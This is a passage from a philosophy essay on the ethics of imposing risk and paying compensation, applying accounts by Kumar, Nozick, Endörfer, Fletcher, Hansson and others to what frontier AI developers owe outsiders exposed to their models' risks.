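Several philosophers locate it in how the risk-imposer treats the risk-bearer. Maheshwari and Nyholm review four such accounts in *Dominating Risk Impositions*.

Aaron James begins with people's interest in avoiding risks, especially those outside their personal control. A man who can choose whether to put the gun to his own head has control over his exposure, while the sleeper has none. But hardly anyone controls the risks that come from other people's ordinary lives. Adam has no say over the sober drivers on his street either, so a lack of control cannot be all that distinguishes Beth from them. Maheshwari and Nyholm object instead that James considers the control the sleeper lacks but not the control the shooter takes.

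Rahul Kumar's account does distinguish Beth from the sober drivers. People may legitimately expect drivers to keep the danger within acceptable limits, and Beth failed to do so whether or not she hit anyone. This fits the driving case well, partly because people know roughly what the limits are from speed limits and drink-driving laws. Frontier AI has no such settled limits, and without an independent standard of acceptable risk, outsiders cannot tell what they are entitled to expect. Kumar also describes the drunk driver as taking another person's life in his hands, but Maheshwari and Nyholm object that the broken expectation doesn't explain why doing that is so bad.

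John Oberdiek compares risks to traps laid in a person's path. An autonomous life requires an adequate range of options, and a trap removes some of the safe ones, even if the person never learns about it. In one example, all the red cars of a certain model explode in use and the blue ones do not. A buyer who knows nothing of the defect has still lost the option of safely driving a red one.

Steigleder replies that many risks remove no options from most of the people they threaten. The worker without the trait, for example, can still breathe the toxin safely. One could say that he has lost the option of working there without fear for his health, since he can't know that he lacks the trait, but then the danger of illness restricts him, and describing this as a lost option adds little. And people are often not wronged by losing an option. When holes dug in a pavement for new pipes force people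 to cross the street, they have no grounds for complaint if the workers fenced the holes and left a safe way round.

Maria Paola Ferretti sets autonomy aside and considers only how many options a person has. She treats risk as an external obstacle that reduces those options, and therefore the person's freedom. Her account is simpler than Oberdiek's, but it has trouble with the case of the sleeper, who was not using her options during the night and had all of them again in the morning. Maheshwari and Nyholm object that the account leaves out the shooter's power over the sleeper, which is central to their own account of risk as domination.

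All four accounts look for something wrong with the risky act apart from the death that did not happen. Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, builds on work by Tom Parr and Adam Slavny to give a more direct answer. Most people would say the shooter acted wrongly because she could have killed someone. On this view, risking a death is wrong because killing is wrong, even when nobody dies. This also explains why it is worse to risk someone's life than to risk her bicycle. It does not settle which risks people may take. Killing someone with a car is wrong, but Maheshwari accepts that driving to work is permissible, because its benefits can outweigh the reason not to risk killing someone.

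### The problem of paralysis

If people have a right not to be killed or injured by others, perhaps they also have a right not to be put at risk of death or injury. Such a right would explain what Beth and the shooter did wrong, but it would also forbid sober driving and most cooking. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, uses the example of a man making toast. There is a tiny chance, perhaps one in billions, that the toaster will start a fire and kill his neighbour, but surely the man does not violate his neighbour's rights by making toast. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis, because people who respected a right against all risk could do almost nothing.

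Rights theorists have tried two main solutions. They can limit the right to risks above some threshold, or keep a right against every risk but let people infringe it for good enough reasons, provided they compensate.

A threshold would permit toast. But suppose it is one in 500,000, a figure Smith uses for the sake of argument, and the shooter first picks at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The chance of killing the sleeper is then

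1/100,000 × 1/6 = 1/600,000,

which falls below the threshold. The shooter still has no business pulling the trigger, and anyone who saw her could use force to stop her.

Thresholds also go wrong when many people share a risk. In an example of David McCarthy's that Smith discusses, a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond he shares with one neighbour, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming her. If he dumps it in a river with a million people living downstream, it has a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of them. With a threshold between these two figures, only the pond infringes anybody's right. Yet if the risks are independent, the chance that the river harms at least one person is

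1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 percent.

Like the river, a frontier model could expose many people to a risk that is small for each of them but large in total. A one-in-a-million chance of death for each of eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, yet a threshold applied to each person's risk separately might allow it.

Smith keeps the threshold but changes what it measures. If the shooter killed the sleeper, the death would need no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in one of the chambers. The neighbour's death from the toast would need one, such as faulty wiring and a man who slept through the alarm. Smith proposes a right against acts that could harm someone without any such special explanation, however improbable the harm, so the number of revolvers makes no difference.

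Smith's test might cover much AI misuse, since a criminal's misuse of a tool that millions of people can buy would need no special explanation. It seems less helpful with catastrophes in which a system acts against its maker's wishes, because the test depends on whether such an event would be a freak accident or what one should expect, and experts disagree about that.

The other response is to deny that rights are absolute. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, gives the example of someone who suddenly needs a drug to survive and takes a little from the supply of a neighbour who is away. Taking the drug infringes the neighbour's right but is permissible, though the taker must compensate the neighbour. McCarthy argues that people likewise have a right that others not impose any risk on them, which others may infringe if the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on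 the right-holder. McCarthy measures that burden as expected harm, severity times probability, so everyday activities need very little justification. Speeding needs a justification something like a critically injured passenger, and in normal circumstances no benefit could justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation.

Smith doubts that a right can be so weak that a wish for toast outweighs it. McCarthy's arithmetic also gives the wrong answer in one case. A Sunday drive for pleasure might impose a one-in-a-million risk of death on someone who lives near the road. Shooting at that person with a gun that has a bullet in one of a million chambers imposes the same risk and might give the same pleasure, but most people would permit only the drive. McCarthy suggests that intentions make the difference, because the shooter means to endanger the person and the driver doesn't. In reply, Smith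 imagines a man with a broken toaster who plays Russian roulette on somebody only because a third party has promised him toast. The man doesn't want to endanger anyone, but that hardly makes his act better. AI developers don't intend the risks they impose either. If Smith is right, that does little to justify those risks, and any justification has to rest on their purpose and size.

The duty to compensate brings the paralysis back. If every infringement requires payment, a man making toast owes something to everyone in his building each morning because he exposes them to a small risk of fire. Finding them all and calculating what he owes would cost far more than his breakfast, so if he may act only when he can pay, he would in practice have to give up toast. Paying only if a fire broke out would be practical, but a neighbour who escaped harm would get nothing, although on this theory he infringed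 her right too. *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* argues against the assumption that infringing a right creates a duty to compensate, partly because of cases in which the infringer is blameless. Dropping the assumption would free the man from this duty, but it might also mean that a careful developer owes outsiders nothing.

### Sufficient reasons

Steigleder thinks a theory of rights can avoid paralysis if it also counts the rights of the person who acts. Nobody may expose others to a risk of relevant harm without sufficient reasons. But everyone has a right, within limits, to do things that may endanger others, because a ban on all such acts would leave people with very little freedom. Steigleder therefore distinguishes risks to freedom from risks to well-being. A general ban on imposing risks to freedom would restrict people's actions too much, but a general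 permission to impose risks to well-being would endanger the people exposed too much, so anyone who imposes a risk to well-being needs reasons that justify it.

One obvious objection is that the principles leave open which reasons are "sufficient". Steigleder replies that such principles can only give direction, and that a general theory of rights has to fill them in. That is fair, and the principles do at least establish who must provide the justification. Cooking and ordinary driving look like risks to freedom, but releasing a frontier model looks more like a risk to well-being. Requiring a justification for each release would restrict a few companies and sometimes delay their customers' access, while a general permission would expose everyone to whatever those companies chose to release.

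Steigleder also answers Perry's point about ignorance with an example. A man finds a pistol on a table and, without knowing whether it is loaded, aims it at his companion and pulls the trigger. The magazine turns out to be empty, so there was never any real danger. The man still acted wrongly, because he had to assume that the pistol might be loaded. Similarly, nobody knows in advance exactly what a frontier AI model can do, so a developer may still have been wrong to release a model that turns out to have been incapable of the harm people feared.

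### The patients whom nothing happened to

If a risk wrongs people only by harming them, and harms them only through its effects, most of the hospital's patients have no complaint about the model. The exceptions would be any who worried about it. On this view, the company could reduce the harm by keeping quiet. For about three months, nobody told Australians that an OpenAI agent had entered their Medicare portal, so they could not worry about it, but it would be strange to count that delay in the company's favour.

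On James's account, every patient has a complaint because none of them controlled the exposure, and giving them a say in the release would address that complaint more directly than paying them. On Kumar's account, the company wronged nobody if it tested the model and added the safeguards that outsiders could legitimately expect. Otherwise it wronged every patient, even though the year passed without harm.

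Oberdiek and Ferretti would ask whether the hospital was still a safe option. If no criminal was ever going to attack it, the patients are like the worker without the trait, and it is hard to name an option they lost. When people do lose options, Ferretti suggests compensating them with new ones, which a developer would probably accept more readily than giving them control.

McCarthy and Steigleder would judge the release by what the company could reasonably have known at the time, so the harmless year changes nothing. The company may have acted permissibly if its reasons were good enough, but it needed those reasons from the first day. McCarthy's measure of the burden even suggests what a payment might look like. If an attack would do a patient harm worth $100,000, and the model created a one-in-a-million chance of it, her burden is

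$100,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 cents.

Few people would bother to claim ten cents, but a company that owed ten cents to each of eight billion people would owe $800 million.

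## How can compensation justify a risk, and who must be paid?

Instead of paying every hospital patient ten cents in advance, the company could pay $100,000 to each patient whom an attack actually harms. Over many releases the two schemes would cost about the same, but a harmed patient would get a million times as much under the second. People who think payment can justify a risk therefore still have to decide who should be paid, how much, and whether some risks are wrong no matter how much is paid.

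In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick pictures a person's rights as a line around her. Others may cross the line if she consents. Nozick asks whether they may also cross it without her consent, as long as they compensate her.

For an act that merely risks crossing the line, he considers three rules. Society could prohibit the act and punish anyone who does it, even if nobody gets hurt. It could permit the act provided that whoever does it pays the people actually harmed. Or it could permit the act provided that everyone exposed to the risk is paid, whether or not they are harmed.

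Paying everyone exposed to a risk seems fairest to Nozick, but it would be as impractical as paying the neighbours whenever one makes toast. Paying only the victims is far easier. People can also convert either kind of payment into the other. If everyone exposed pools their small payments, the pool can pay the victims in full. Someone entitled to a large payment if harmed can sell that right to a company beforehand for a small, certain sum.

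The legal philosopher Charles Fried suggested that compensation need not be money. People would let one another impose the normal risks of life, such as those of driving, and each person's freedom to impose these risks would make up for having to bear them. Nozick objects that a child who dies in an accident has borne the risk without ever enjoying the freedom. With frontier AI, the exchange fails for adults too, because a hospital patient cannot impose a comparable risk on an AI developer.

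### How much is enough?

On Nozick's definition, a payment fully compensates a person for an act if it leaves her no worse off than she would have been had the act not happened. He assumes that she takes reasonable precautions. If a hospital failed to keep backups that would have limited the damage from a cyberattack, the payment covers only what a prudent hospital would have lost. But a prudent hospital would have paid for the backups, so whoever created the danger seems to owe that money too. The amount owed could include some of what organisations spend following Anthropic's advice to defend themselves with AI.

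Full compensation may be too little. Suppose a developer would pay up to $100 for permission to expose a patient to some risk, and the patient would accept anything from $2 upwards. Any price in between would leave both better off. If the developer doesn't ask and pays $2 afterwards, the patient is fully compensated, but the developer keeps the entire gain of $98. Nozick thinks this divides the gain unfairly and arbitrarily. He contrasts full compensation with market compensation, the price the two would have agreed on if they had negotiated first.

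Nobody can calculate market compensation without holding the negotiations. Handfield makes this point in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance* about people who are paid for losing a right, but allows that a payment could be so generous that nobody would have grounds to complain. A developer with $98 to spare could afford a generous payment.

Under the rule that Nozick himself calls the "Principle of Compensation", the people compensated are those forbidden to impose a risk, rather than those exposed to it. When society bans an act because it might harm others, and the ban puts someone at a disadvantage compared with everyone else, those who gain security from the ban must compensate that person. An epileptic who may not drive could claim the cost of taxis, but a manufacturer who has to give up a dangerous process and can still earn a living in other ways could claim nothing.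 A developer who has to hold back one model looks more like the manufacturer, so on this view a government could probably stop a release without compensating the developer.

### Fear, death and empty pockets

Some things frighten people even when they know they will be fully compensated. Nozick imagines a man who hears that someone may break his arm in the next month and will pay him $2,000 if it happens. Even if $2,000 would fully make up for a broken arm, the man would spend the month afraid. He would be much less nervous if he heard that someone might take his car and pay him for the car and the inconvenience.

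Nozick concludes that the public has a legitimate interest in prohibiting assaults rather than merely requiring attackers to pay compensation. An attacker could compensate his victim for the fear as well as for a broken arm, but nobody would compensate the many other people who were afraid and escaped, because no particular attacker caused their fear. Keeping the attacks secret would not help, since people would still know that the rules permitted attacks and, without reports, could not estimate their own chances of being attacked.

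A fraudulent payment that a bank refunds the next day seems more like the car than the broken arm. An attack that shuts down a hospital during one's operation is more like the broken arm. The argument from fear would therefore permit some of the risks of a frontier model if compensation were paid, and prohibit others. But Nozick admits that people who grew up amid frequent attacks might hardly fear them. This makes fear a rather unstable basis for a prohibition, because it would give the least protection to people who had become used to danger.

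Nozick also notes that acts can each be too safe to frighten anyone but add up to a frightening total. Banning them all would be too strict, but allowing only some would require a central body to decide which are valuable enough. AI releases may be like this if each new model adds a little danger and people mostly fear the total.

Justifying a risk by payment also assumes that money can make up for the injury and that the payer has enough of it, and Nozick is unsure about both. Money paid after a death does little for the person who died. If death cannot be compensated, he suggests, the next best thing might be to pay everyone exposed to the risk while they can still use the money. When the payer lacks the means, he asks why some people should have to bear the losses that come from other people's freedom. Yet he hesitates to forbid every risky act by someone without money or insurance, because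 many of those acts would never have harmed anyone and a society that banned them all would hardly be free.

### Asking first, or taking and paying

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguish who holds a right from how the law protects it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must get the holder's consent and pay a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy the right without consent by paying a value that the state sets, even if the holder would have asked for more. The law can also make a right inalienable, so that even a willing holder may not sell it.

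The same house can have all three kinds of protection. A neighbour who wants it must persuade the owner to sell, whereas the government can take it for public use and pay what it is worth. If the owner is drunk, the law may not let him sell it.

A rule that requires consent is a property rule, and a rule that lets someone impose a risk and pay for it is a liability rule. If a developer must pay everyone exposed, people have a right against the risk itself, which the developer buys without their consent. If it must pay only victims, people have a right against the harm, and a person who escapes harm has lost nothing the law protects.

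According to *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, the International Center for Law & Economics' commentary on the article, property rules suit cases where the right is hard to value but negotiation is cheap, while liability rules suit cases where the value is clearer but negotiation is expensive. No frontier AI developer can bargain with billions of people, which favours a liability rule. But experts' estimates of the danger differ so much that a court could not easily value it, which favours a property rule. If the law nevertheless adopts a liability rule because a property rule is unworkable, courts should expect to get many of the values wrong.

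### What people could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory of contractualism starts from what people can justify to one another. An act is wrong if it would break any set of general rules that nobody could reasonably reject. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) explains that people may object to a rule only because of what it does to them individually, so they cannot add their complaints together. An objection fails if every alternative rule would burden somebody else much more heavily.

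Suppose that killing a man named Bob would spare ten million people some slight discomfort. Bob's objection to a rule that permits it is that he would die. The strongest objection to a rule that forbids it is one person's slight discomfort. Ten million people have that objection, but none of their objections is as strong as Bob's, so it would be wrong to kill him.

Contractualists ask what anyone in a certain position would have reason to want instead of consulting actual people, so Dworkin's doubt about hypothetical consent applies to them too. But their theory protects someone with a grave complaint in a way that a majority vote would not.

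Contractualists disagree about how to treat complaints about risk, and their main example is a farmer called Jeb, who comes from the work of Rahul Kumar. Jeb is Amish and gets no benefit from air travel, but he lives under a busy flight path. Ten million people are in the same position, and each has a one-in-a-million chance, over a lifetime, that debris from an aircraft will hit them. The expected number of victims is

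10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10.

One day, while Jeb is tilling his field, a piece of debris hits him and he loses his left arm.

Under ex ante contractualism, we compare the complaints people have before the outcome is known. Jeb's complaint is that he faces a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury, a risk people accept every day when they cycle to work. A passenger who had to give up flying would have a stronger complaint, so flights may go ahead.

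Ex post contractualism considers in advance the complaints that people will have once the expected harm has occurred. With ten victims expected, somebody will almost certainly suffer an injury like Jeb's, even though nobody knows who, and that person's complaint counts in full. Losing an arm is much worse than losing the chance to fly, so without compensation the flights must stop.

Critics say this view would prohibit most of modern life. Endörfer replies that compensation removes much of the problem. In the case of flying, if victims receive enough money to make up for their injuries, the heaviest burden falls instead on the passengers who would have to give up flying, so the flights may continue.

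Ex ante contractualists can also require compensation, because a promise of payment improves Jeb's prospects, and he could reject a rule that denied him that promise when compensation was available. But they would still permit the flights if no compensation were available, whereas ex post contractualists would permit them only if compensation were paid.

### Two dollars for an arm

Endörfer assumes that $500,000 would fully make up for Jeb's injury. Suppose that it takes $2 million instead, which is no less invented but leaves less doubt about whether it is enough. An airline could pay everyone exposed the value of the injury multiplied by its probability, which is $2 each, or it could pay each victim in full:

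- everyone exposed: 10,000,000 × $2 = $20 million
- victims only: 10 × $2,000,000 = $20 million

The totals are equal only on average. If the accidents are independent, there is about a 1-in-20 chance of sixteen or more victims, and paying them would then cost at least $32 million.

If Jeb cares only about the average payoff, then before the accident, $2 for certain is worth exactly as much to him as a one-in-a-million chance of $2 million. He should therefore prefer $3 from the airline to that chance. Under ex ante contractualism, only his position before the accident matters, so he has no ground for rejecting a rule that gives him $3 and no further help after he loses his arm. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb that the $3 is all he is owed, and calls this the callousness objection.

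Ten million people with $2 each could pool their payments and give every victim $2 million. But hardly anyone would join a fund over $2, and the airline could pay the ten victims directly. Endörfer would call it callous to abandon Jeb even if he had freely chosen the small payment. That is more debatable, since people do sometimes have to live with the consequences of declining insurance. This disagreement matters less for frontier AI, where nobody has offered outsiders the choice.

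Perhaps Jeb is owed help on other grounds, since people have a duty to aid someone who is badly hurt if they can do so without much sacrifice, even if no one has wronged that person. Endörfer replies that if this duty covers only emergency care, Jeb still has no prosthetic arm and no replacement for his lost income, so the callousness remains. If the duty is as generous as full compensation, ex post contractualists can also rely on it to permit air travel. Ex ante contractualism then loses its main advantage, which is that it prohibits less. The first objection is convincing, but the second shows only that the two views would agree about air travel, which doesn't make the ex ante view wrong.

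In *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing*, Cai (2022) defends compensation from an ex ante perspective. Cai argues that society imposes many common risks on people through its choice of institutions, and may do so only if it guarantees victims enough compensation to reduce their harm to a reasonable extent. Cai's argument supports social insurance because it holds that everyone who benefits from the risk should share the cost. Cai adds that the guarantee would make the people exposed less afraid.

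Endörfer agrees that society needs something like this compensation principle, but argues that in many important cases ex ante contractualism can't support it. People live with one-in-a-million risks every day without much fear of going uncompensated. If they are somewhat afraid, the airline can offset that fear by slightly raising the advance payment, without paying the victims anything afterward.

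The result is much the same if Jeb is cautious and doesn't judge a gamble by its average payoff. He would want more than $2 to give up the promise of $2 million, but he would accept some price. Endörfer mentions $10,000, which comes to $100 billion for ten million people. At that price, the scheme's funders might insist on paying only victims. But a much smaller sum would probably satisfy Jeb. If $5 were enough, the bill would be $50 million instead of $20 million, a difference of three cents each for a billion passengers. Contractualists cannot add those three cents together across passengers, so no passenger has much to complain about.

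The airline could also pay everyone $2 and the victims an additional $2 million. Beforehand, this is worth $4 to each person. So if the airline instead offered everyone $4 and the victims nothing more, an ex ante contractualist would again have no grounds to object.

An ex ante contractualist might do better to appeal to how a rule lets people treat one another, rather than to their prospects. Both kinds of contractualist accept that people can reject a rule on this ground. Endörfer gives the example of a rule that would let anyone aim a six-chambered gun with five bullets at a stranger's legs, pull the trigger once, and pay for any injury. People could reject this rule even if the payment fully made up for the wound. Perhaps they could also reject a rule that leaves Jeb in his field with $2. But then the objection would depend on how the rule treats Jeb instead of on his prospects beforehand,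 which the ex ante view was supposed to rely on.

### When nobody can pay the victim

Ex post contractualism avoids the callousness objection but has difficulties when compensation is too expensive or impossible. If it is too expensive, the people who would have to pay can reject the rule, and Endörfer thinks the activity should then usually stop. If debris would kill Jeb instead of injuring him, no payment could compensate him, so air travel would have to stop unless a ban would do comparable harm to more people.

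Ambulances are an example of this exception. If speeding ambulances kill one person but save two who would otherwise have died, the complaints on each side are equally grave, so the additional life saved can justify the speeding. The same reasoning would not justify running red lights to deliver medicine for a cold. A developer could use this argument only if it had good evidence that withholding a model would lead to deaths.

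For Endörfer, a harm counts in full only if it is foreseeable, meaning that one should expect at least one person to suffer it. One version of this test requires that each of n people face a risk of roughly 1/n, and another requires that it be close to certain that at least one person will suffer the harm. The two are not quite equivalent, because a risk of exactly 1/n to each person, as in the case of the chemical dumped in the river, produces a victim only about 63 percent of the time. The difference doesn't matter for Jeb's neighbours, because with ten victims expected, the chance of at least one is above 99.99 percent.

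Ex post contractualism faces a problem when a danger threatens everyone together. Suppose a model had a 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. Each person's risk of death would be 1 percent and the expected toll would be 80 million, but there would be a 99 percent chance that nobody died. If the chance of at least one victim is what matters, an ex post contractualist may discount these deaths as improbable, but not the injuries from debris under the flight path. The view would then be stricter about falling debris than about extinction, which is hard to accept. Its defenders therefore need a separate rule for correlated risks.

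### Payment that nobody makes

In cost-benefit analysis, compensation is often only hypothetical. The analyst adds up the gains and losses from a project and recommends it if the gains are larger. Calabresi and Melamed describe economic efficiency in a similar way, where a change is an improvement if those who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay.

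Suppose a release brings its developer and customers $100 million and does $20 million of harm to outsiders. If those who gain pay the outsiders $20 million, they keep $80 million, and nobody is worse off as long as the money fully makes up for the harm. Cost-benefit analysis recommends the release even if they pay nothing and leave the outsiders $20 million worse off.

Nozick cannot accept the second outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* traces this to his belief that people lead separate lives. A person may sensibly accept some pain now for a greater benefit later, because the same person gets the benefit. When one person bears the pain and another gets the benefit, nobody has made a worthwhile sacrifice, and the first person has been used for the sake of the second.

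Nozick applies this to airport noise, which lowers the value of nearby homes. Flights should continue only if passengers gain more than the homeowners lose. Society must also decide who bears the loss. It could leave the loss with the homeowners, spread it among everybody, or charge it to the airports and airlines, and ultimately to their passengers. He thinks it fairest, if feasible, for those who benefit to pay for soundproofing and any remaining loss in home value.

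Calabresi and Melamed don't think efficiency is enough either, and say that a society must also consider how it wants to distribute wealth. They point out that what people would pay for silence may depend on how rich they are. The same is true of safety. If a poor man would accept a risk for $1 and a rich man would demand at least $100, it is cheaper to endanger the poor man. Actual payments have this problem too, but they at least give the poor man the dollar.

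### What a developer would owe

Suppose that a release exposes ten million outsiders to a one-in-a-million chance of a loss that $2 million would make good.

| Rule | What the developer needs before release | Payment to an outsider who escapes harm | Payment to an outsider who suffers harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property rule | Agreement from all ten million | Whatever she agreed to | Whatever she agreed to |
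| Pay everyone exposed | $20 million | $2 | $2 |
| Ex ante contractualism | An acceptable prospect for each person | $2 or nothing, depending on the scheme | $2 or $2 million, depending on the scheme |
| Ex post contractualism | A guarantee of full payment to victims | Nothing | $2 million |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Evidence that the gains exceed $20 million | Nothing | Nothing |

To pay everyone exposed, the developer has to know the probability of harm. If one expert puts it at one in a million and another at one in a thousand, the payment could range from $2 to $2,000 per person, and the total from $20 million to $20 billion. The developer would have an interest in using the lower estimate. People also have little reason to sue for small payments. Nozick discusses a polluter who costs everyone in the United States twenty cents, which is too little for any one person to sue over. He suggests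 letting lawyers sue on behalf of the whole public and pass the money on to those who claim it.

Paying victims avoids much of this, because the developer needs a probability only to decide how much to set aside. But someone has to find the victims. A person whose details were in the files that spies stole with Claude Code would have to learn both that the theft happened and that an AI model played a part in it. So a duty to pay victims would do little without a duty to keep records and notify the people affected. Paying everyone exposed would not require tracing each loss to a particular model.

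If ex post contractualism is right, the guarantee of compensation must also exist on the day of release, because it is part of what makes the release permissible. A company that released a model before considering whether it could compensate victims would have done so without justification, even if it turned out to have the money.

A developer could owe the victims money even if it had tested its model carefully and done nothing wrong. Kumar and Endörfer both use "compensation" for whatever society owes to someone like Jeb, even though the airline that injured him may have inspected every aircraft properly. Douglas and colleagues, by contrast, make moral liability depend on blame.

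Payment does not replace safeguards either. Cai holds that people can reject a risk if a similar benefit is available with less risk, so a developer that could cheaply make its model safer is not permitted to simply pay for the damage instead. The rule about shooting at strangers' legs shows that even full payment cannot justify some ways of treating people. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Endörfer quotes, worried that compensation could otherwise become "a fee that frees one from the obligation of consulting others".

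## Do the general benefits of AI count as payment?

A developer might reply that AI's general benefits already compensate the people exposed to its risks. Railway companies did not compensate everyone who lived beside the tracks, but many of those people got cheaper coal and better-paid work. On this argument, outsiders similarly gain from frontier AI through better medicine, faster growth and cheaper services, even if they never use a chatbot. These benefits spread as widely as the risks, so nobody has to trace eight billion people and calculate what each is owed.

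The argument is strongest where each person's risk is small. The hospital patient's one-in-a-million chance of losing $100,000 came to an expected loss of ten cents. If AI cuts her yearly medical bills by a dollar, she has received ten times that, and Nozick's definition of full compensation doesn't require cash.

Some outsiders seem to benefit from AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) examined 39,849 patient visits at clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians who had an assistant built on an OpenAI model made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study found no statistically significant difference in how patients felt afterwards, and OpenAI staff helped write it. Still, fewer errors are a real benefit to the patients, who bought nothing from OpenAI.

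A version of the argument also appears in tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, calls it the "paradigm of reasonableness". A court weighs a risk's harm to the community against its benefits to the community, and if the benefits are greater, the victim receives no compensation. This has the same flaw as cost-benefit analysis without actual payment. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* adds that this weighing does not distinguish between endangering oneself for some advantage and endangering a stranger for it.

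If the general benefits of AI counted as payment, a woman who lost her savings to an AI-assisted fraud would have no claim, because the model did enough good for other people. Those benefits may be a reason to release the model, but they don't show that anyone has compensated her. To show that, a developer would have to identify what she herself received.

### Fried's pool of normal risks

Charles Fried argues that people exposed to normal risks receive, in return, the freedom to impose such risks on others. He thinks people would rather pool these risks than ban them all. The exchange looks fair because nobody is at a special disadvantage and each person would willingly run the same risks for their own purposes.

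It is hard to find a risk that outsiders impose on an AI developer that would balance the risk its model imposes on them. A farmer could run over an AI engineer, but the engineer also drives and poses the same risk to the farmer. The farmer's use of antibiotics might breed resistant bacteria that one day kill the engineer, which is a serious risk, but the engineer probably takes antibiotics too. After the risks they both create offset each other, the farmer still bears the risk from the model.

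The pool also covers only "normal" risks. Attempted fraud is now so common that a slight increase might count as normal, whereas a new risk of catastrophe surely would not. But if "normal" just means familiar, a company could bring almost any danger into the pool by imposing it for long enough.

The chance to join the exchange later, by becoming a user or even founding an AI company, does very little to remove the unfairness to outsiders. Nozick considered a similar reply to his objection about children, which is that those who survive will impose risks on others in their turn, and he thought it did little to remove the unfairness. The reply is even weaker for frontier AI, because children usually grow up to be drivers, but hardly anyone will run a frontier AI company.

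### Fletcher's test of reciprocity

Fletcher rejects the paradigm of reasonableness and instead compares the risks the two parties impose on each other. A victim may recover for harm from a risk "greater in degree and different in order" than those she imposes on the defendant. Two aircraft in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so after a collision one owner has a claim only if the other side was negligent. People on the ground do nothing to endanger aircraft, so the owner of an aircraft that falls on a house must pay even if the pilot flew carefully.

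Fletcher uses the test to explain an English case, *Rylands v. Fletcher* (the shared name is a coincidence). A landowner built a reservoir, and the water broke through an abandoned shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The reservoir was lawful and the landowner had not himself been negligent, but the courts made him pay for the damage. Fletcher thinks the result would have been different in textile country, where mills and reservoirs were common and neighbours would have put one another at similar risk.

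A frontier developer resembles the owner of a reservoir among coal mines, because few companies do what it does and a bank or a health service creates no comparable danger for it. Two frontier developers might resemble neighbours in textile country, with no claim against each other unless one was careless. Users are harder to classify. If most businesses eventually run AI agents that sometimes damage one another's systems, those risks could become as reciprocal as the risks of traffic. But a shopkeeper with one agent would still impose far less risk than a developer releasing a model to millions of people.

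Fletcher thinks a victim's right to compensation does not depend on how useful the risky activity is. In a 1910 Minnesota case, a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock through a two-day storm because putting out to sea would have been foolhardy. The court agreed that he had acted reasonably but still upheld a $500 award for damage to the dock. Fletcher thinks everyone has a right to roughly equal security, and that people left with less of it by an activity should receive compensation in its place. They are not entitled to stop the activity, which society may need.

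So a developer could prove that its model does enormous good, be right to release it, and still owe money to the people the model injures, though not to people who were exposed to the risk but unharmed.

The test does allow excuses. Looking back on the article, Fletcher (1986) said one of its two principles was that there should be no liability if the person who imposed the risk has an excuse. One excuse is unavoidable ignorance. In Utah, a company's blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm so badly that they killed 230 of their young, and the court held that nobody could have been expected to anticipate this. A developer might likewise plead ignorance of a model's strange behaviour, but this would be less convincing from a company that had publicly warned of such behaviour.

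Another excuse is compulsion, as when a cab driver jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman. Developers sometimes feel that competition forces them to release models quickly. But a company that waits mostly risks losing money, while the driver feared for his life. Even a good excuse does not remove the victim's right, and Fletcher suggests that a social insurance scheme might give such victims priority.

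Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason to let reciprocity decide who pays. Two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. For example, if a rescue helicopter that serves a mountain village crashes into a house, Fletcher's test makes the operator liable because the villagers pose no danger to the helicopter. But it seems odd to ignore that the villagers get nearly all the benefit of the flights.

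If Slavny is right, the benefits of AI affect who should pay, but they help the developer's case only where the people injured are also the ones who benefit. The ability to avoid harm counts against the developer, who can delay or restrict a release, while an outsider can do very little. Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, likewise argues that fairness in tort law is largely a matter of apportioning the burdens and benefits of risky activities. Applying this reasoning to AI requires knowing how its benefits are distributed.

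### Hansson's test: an advantage for each person

Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2003 that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that other considerations can override it. Under his criterion, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Maheshwari and Nyholm would add a condition about power.

Of the three tests, this one is the most favourable to a developer, because it doesn't require the outsider to endanger anyone in return or to gain from every risk she faces. A man who never flies may still benefit from living in a society that permits aircraft, because he also gets ambulances and cheap fruit there. Similarly, an outsider might get nothing from one model and still benefit from living where companies can build new ones.

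But the system has to work to *her* advantage, and a good average doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a release affects a thousand people, of whom 900 gain $1,000 each and 100 lose $2,000 each. The average result is

(900 × $1,000 − 100 × $2,000) / 1,000 = a gain of $700.

If nobody can tell beforehand who will lose, one could argue that the release is to everyone's advantage, since each person has a 90 percent chance of gaining. The argument fails for the hundred who lose if they can be identified in advance, for example as people without internet access or junior staff in one trade. Steigleder, whose theory also starts from rights, thinks society should ask whether particular groups carry an inappropriate share of risk and whether it could redistribute that risk. He holds that nobody may sacrifice one person for others, however much the others gain.

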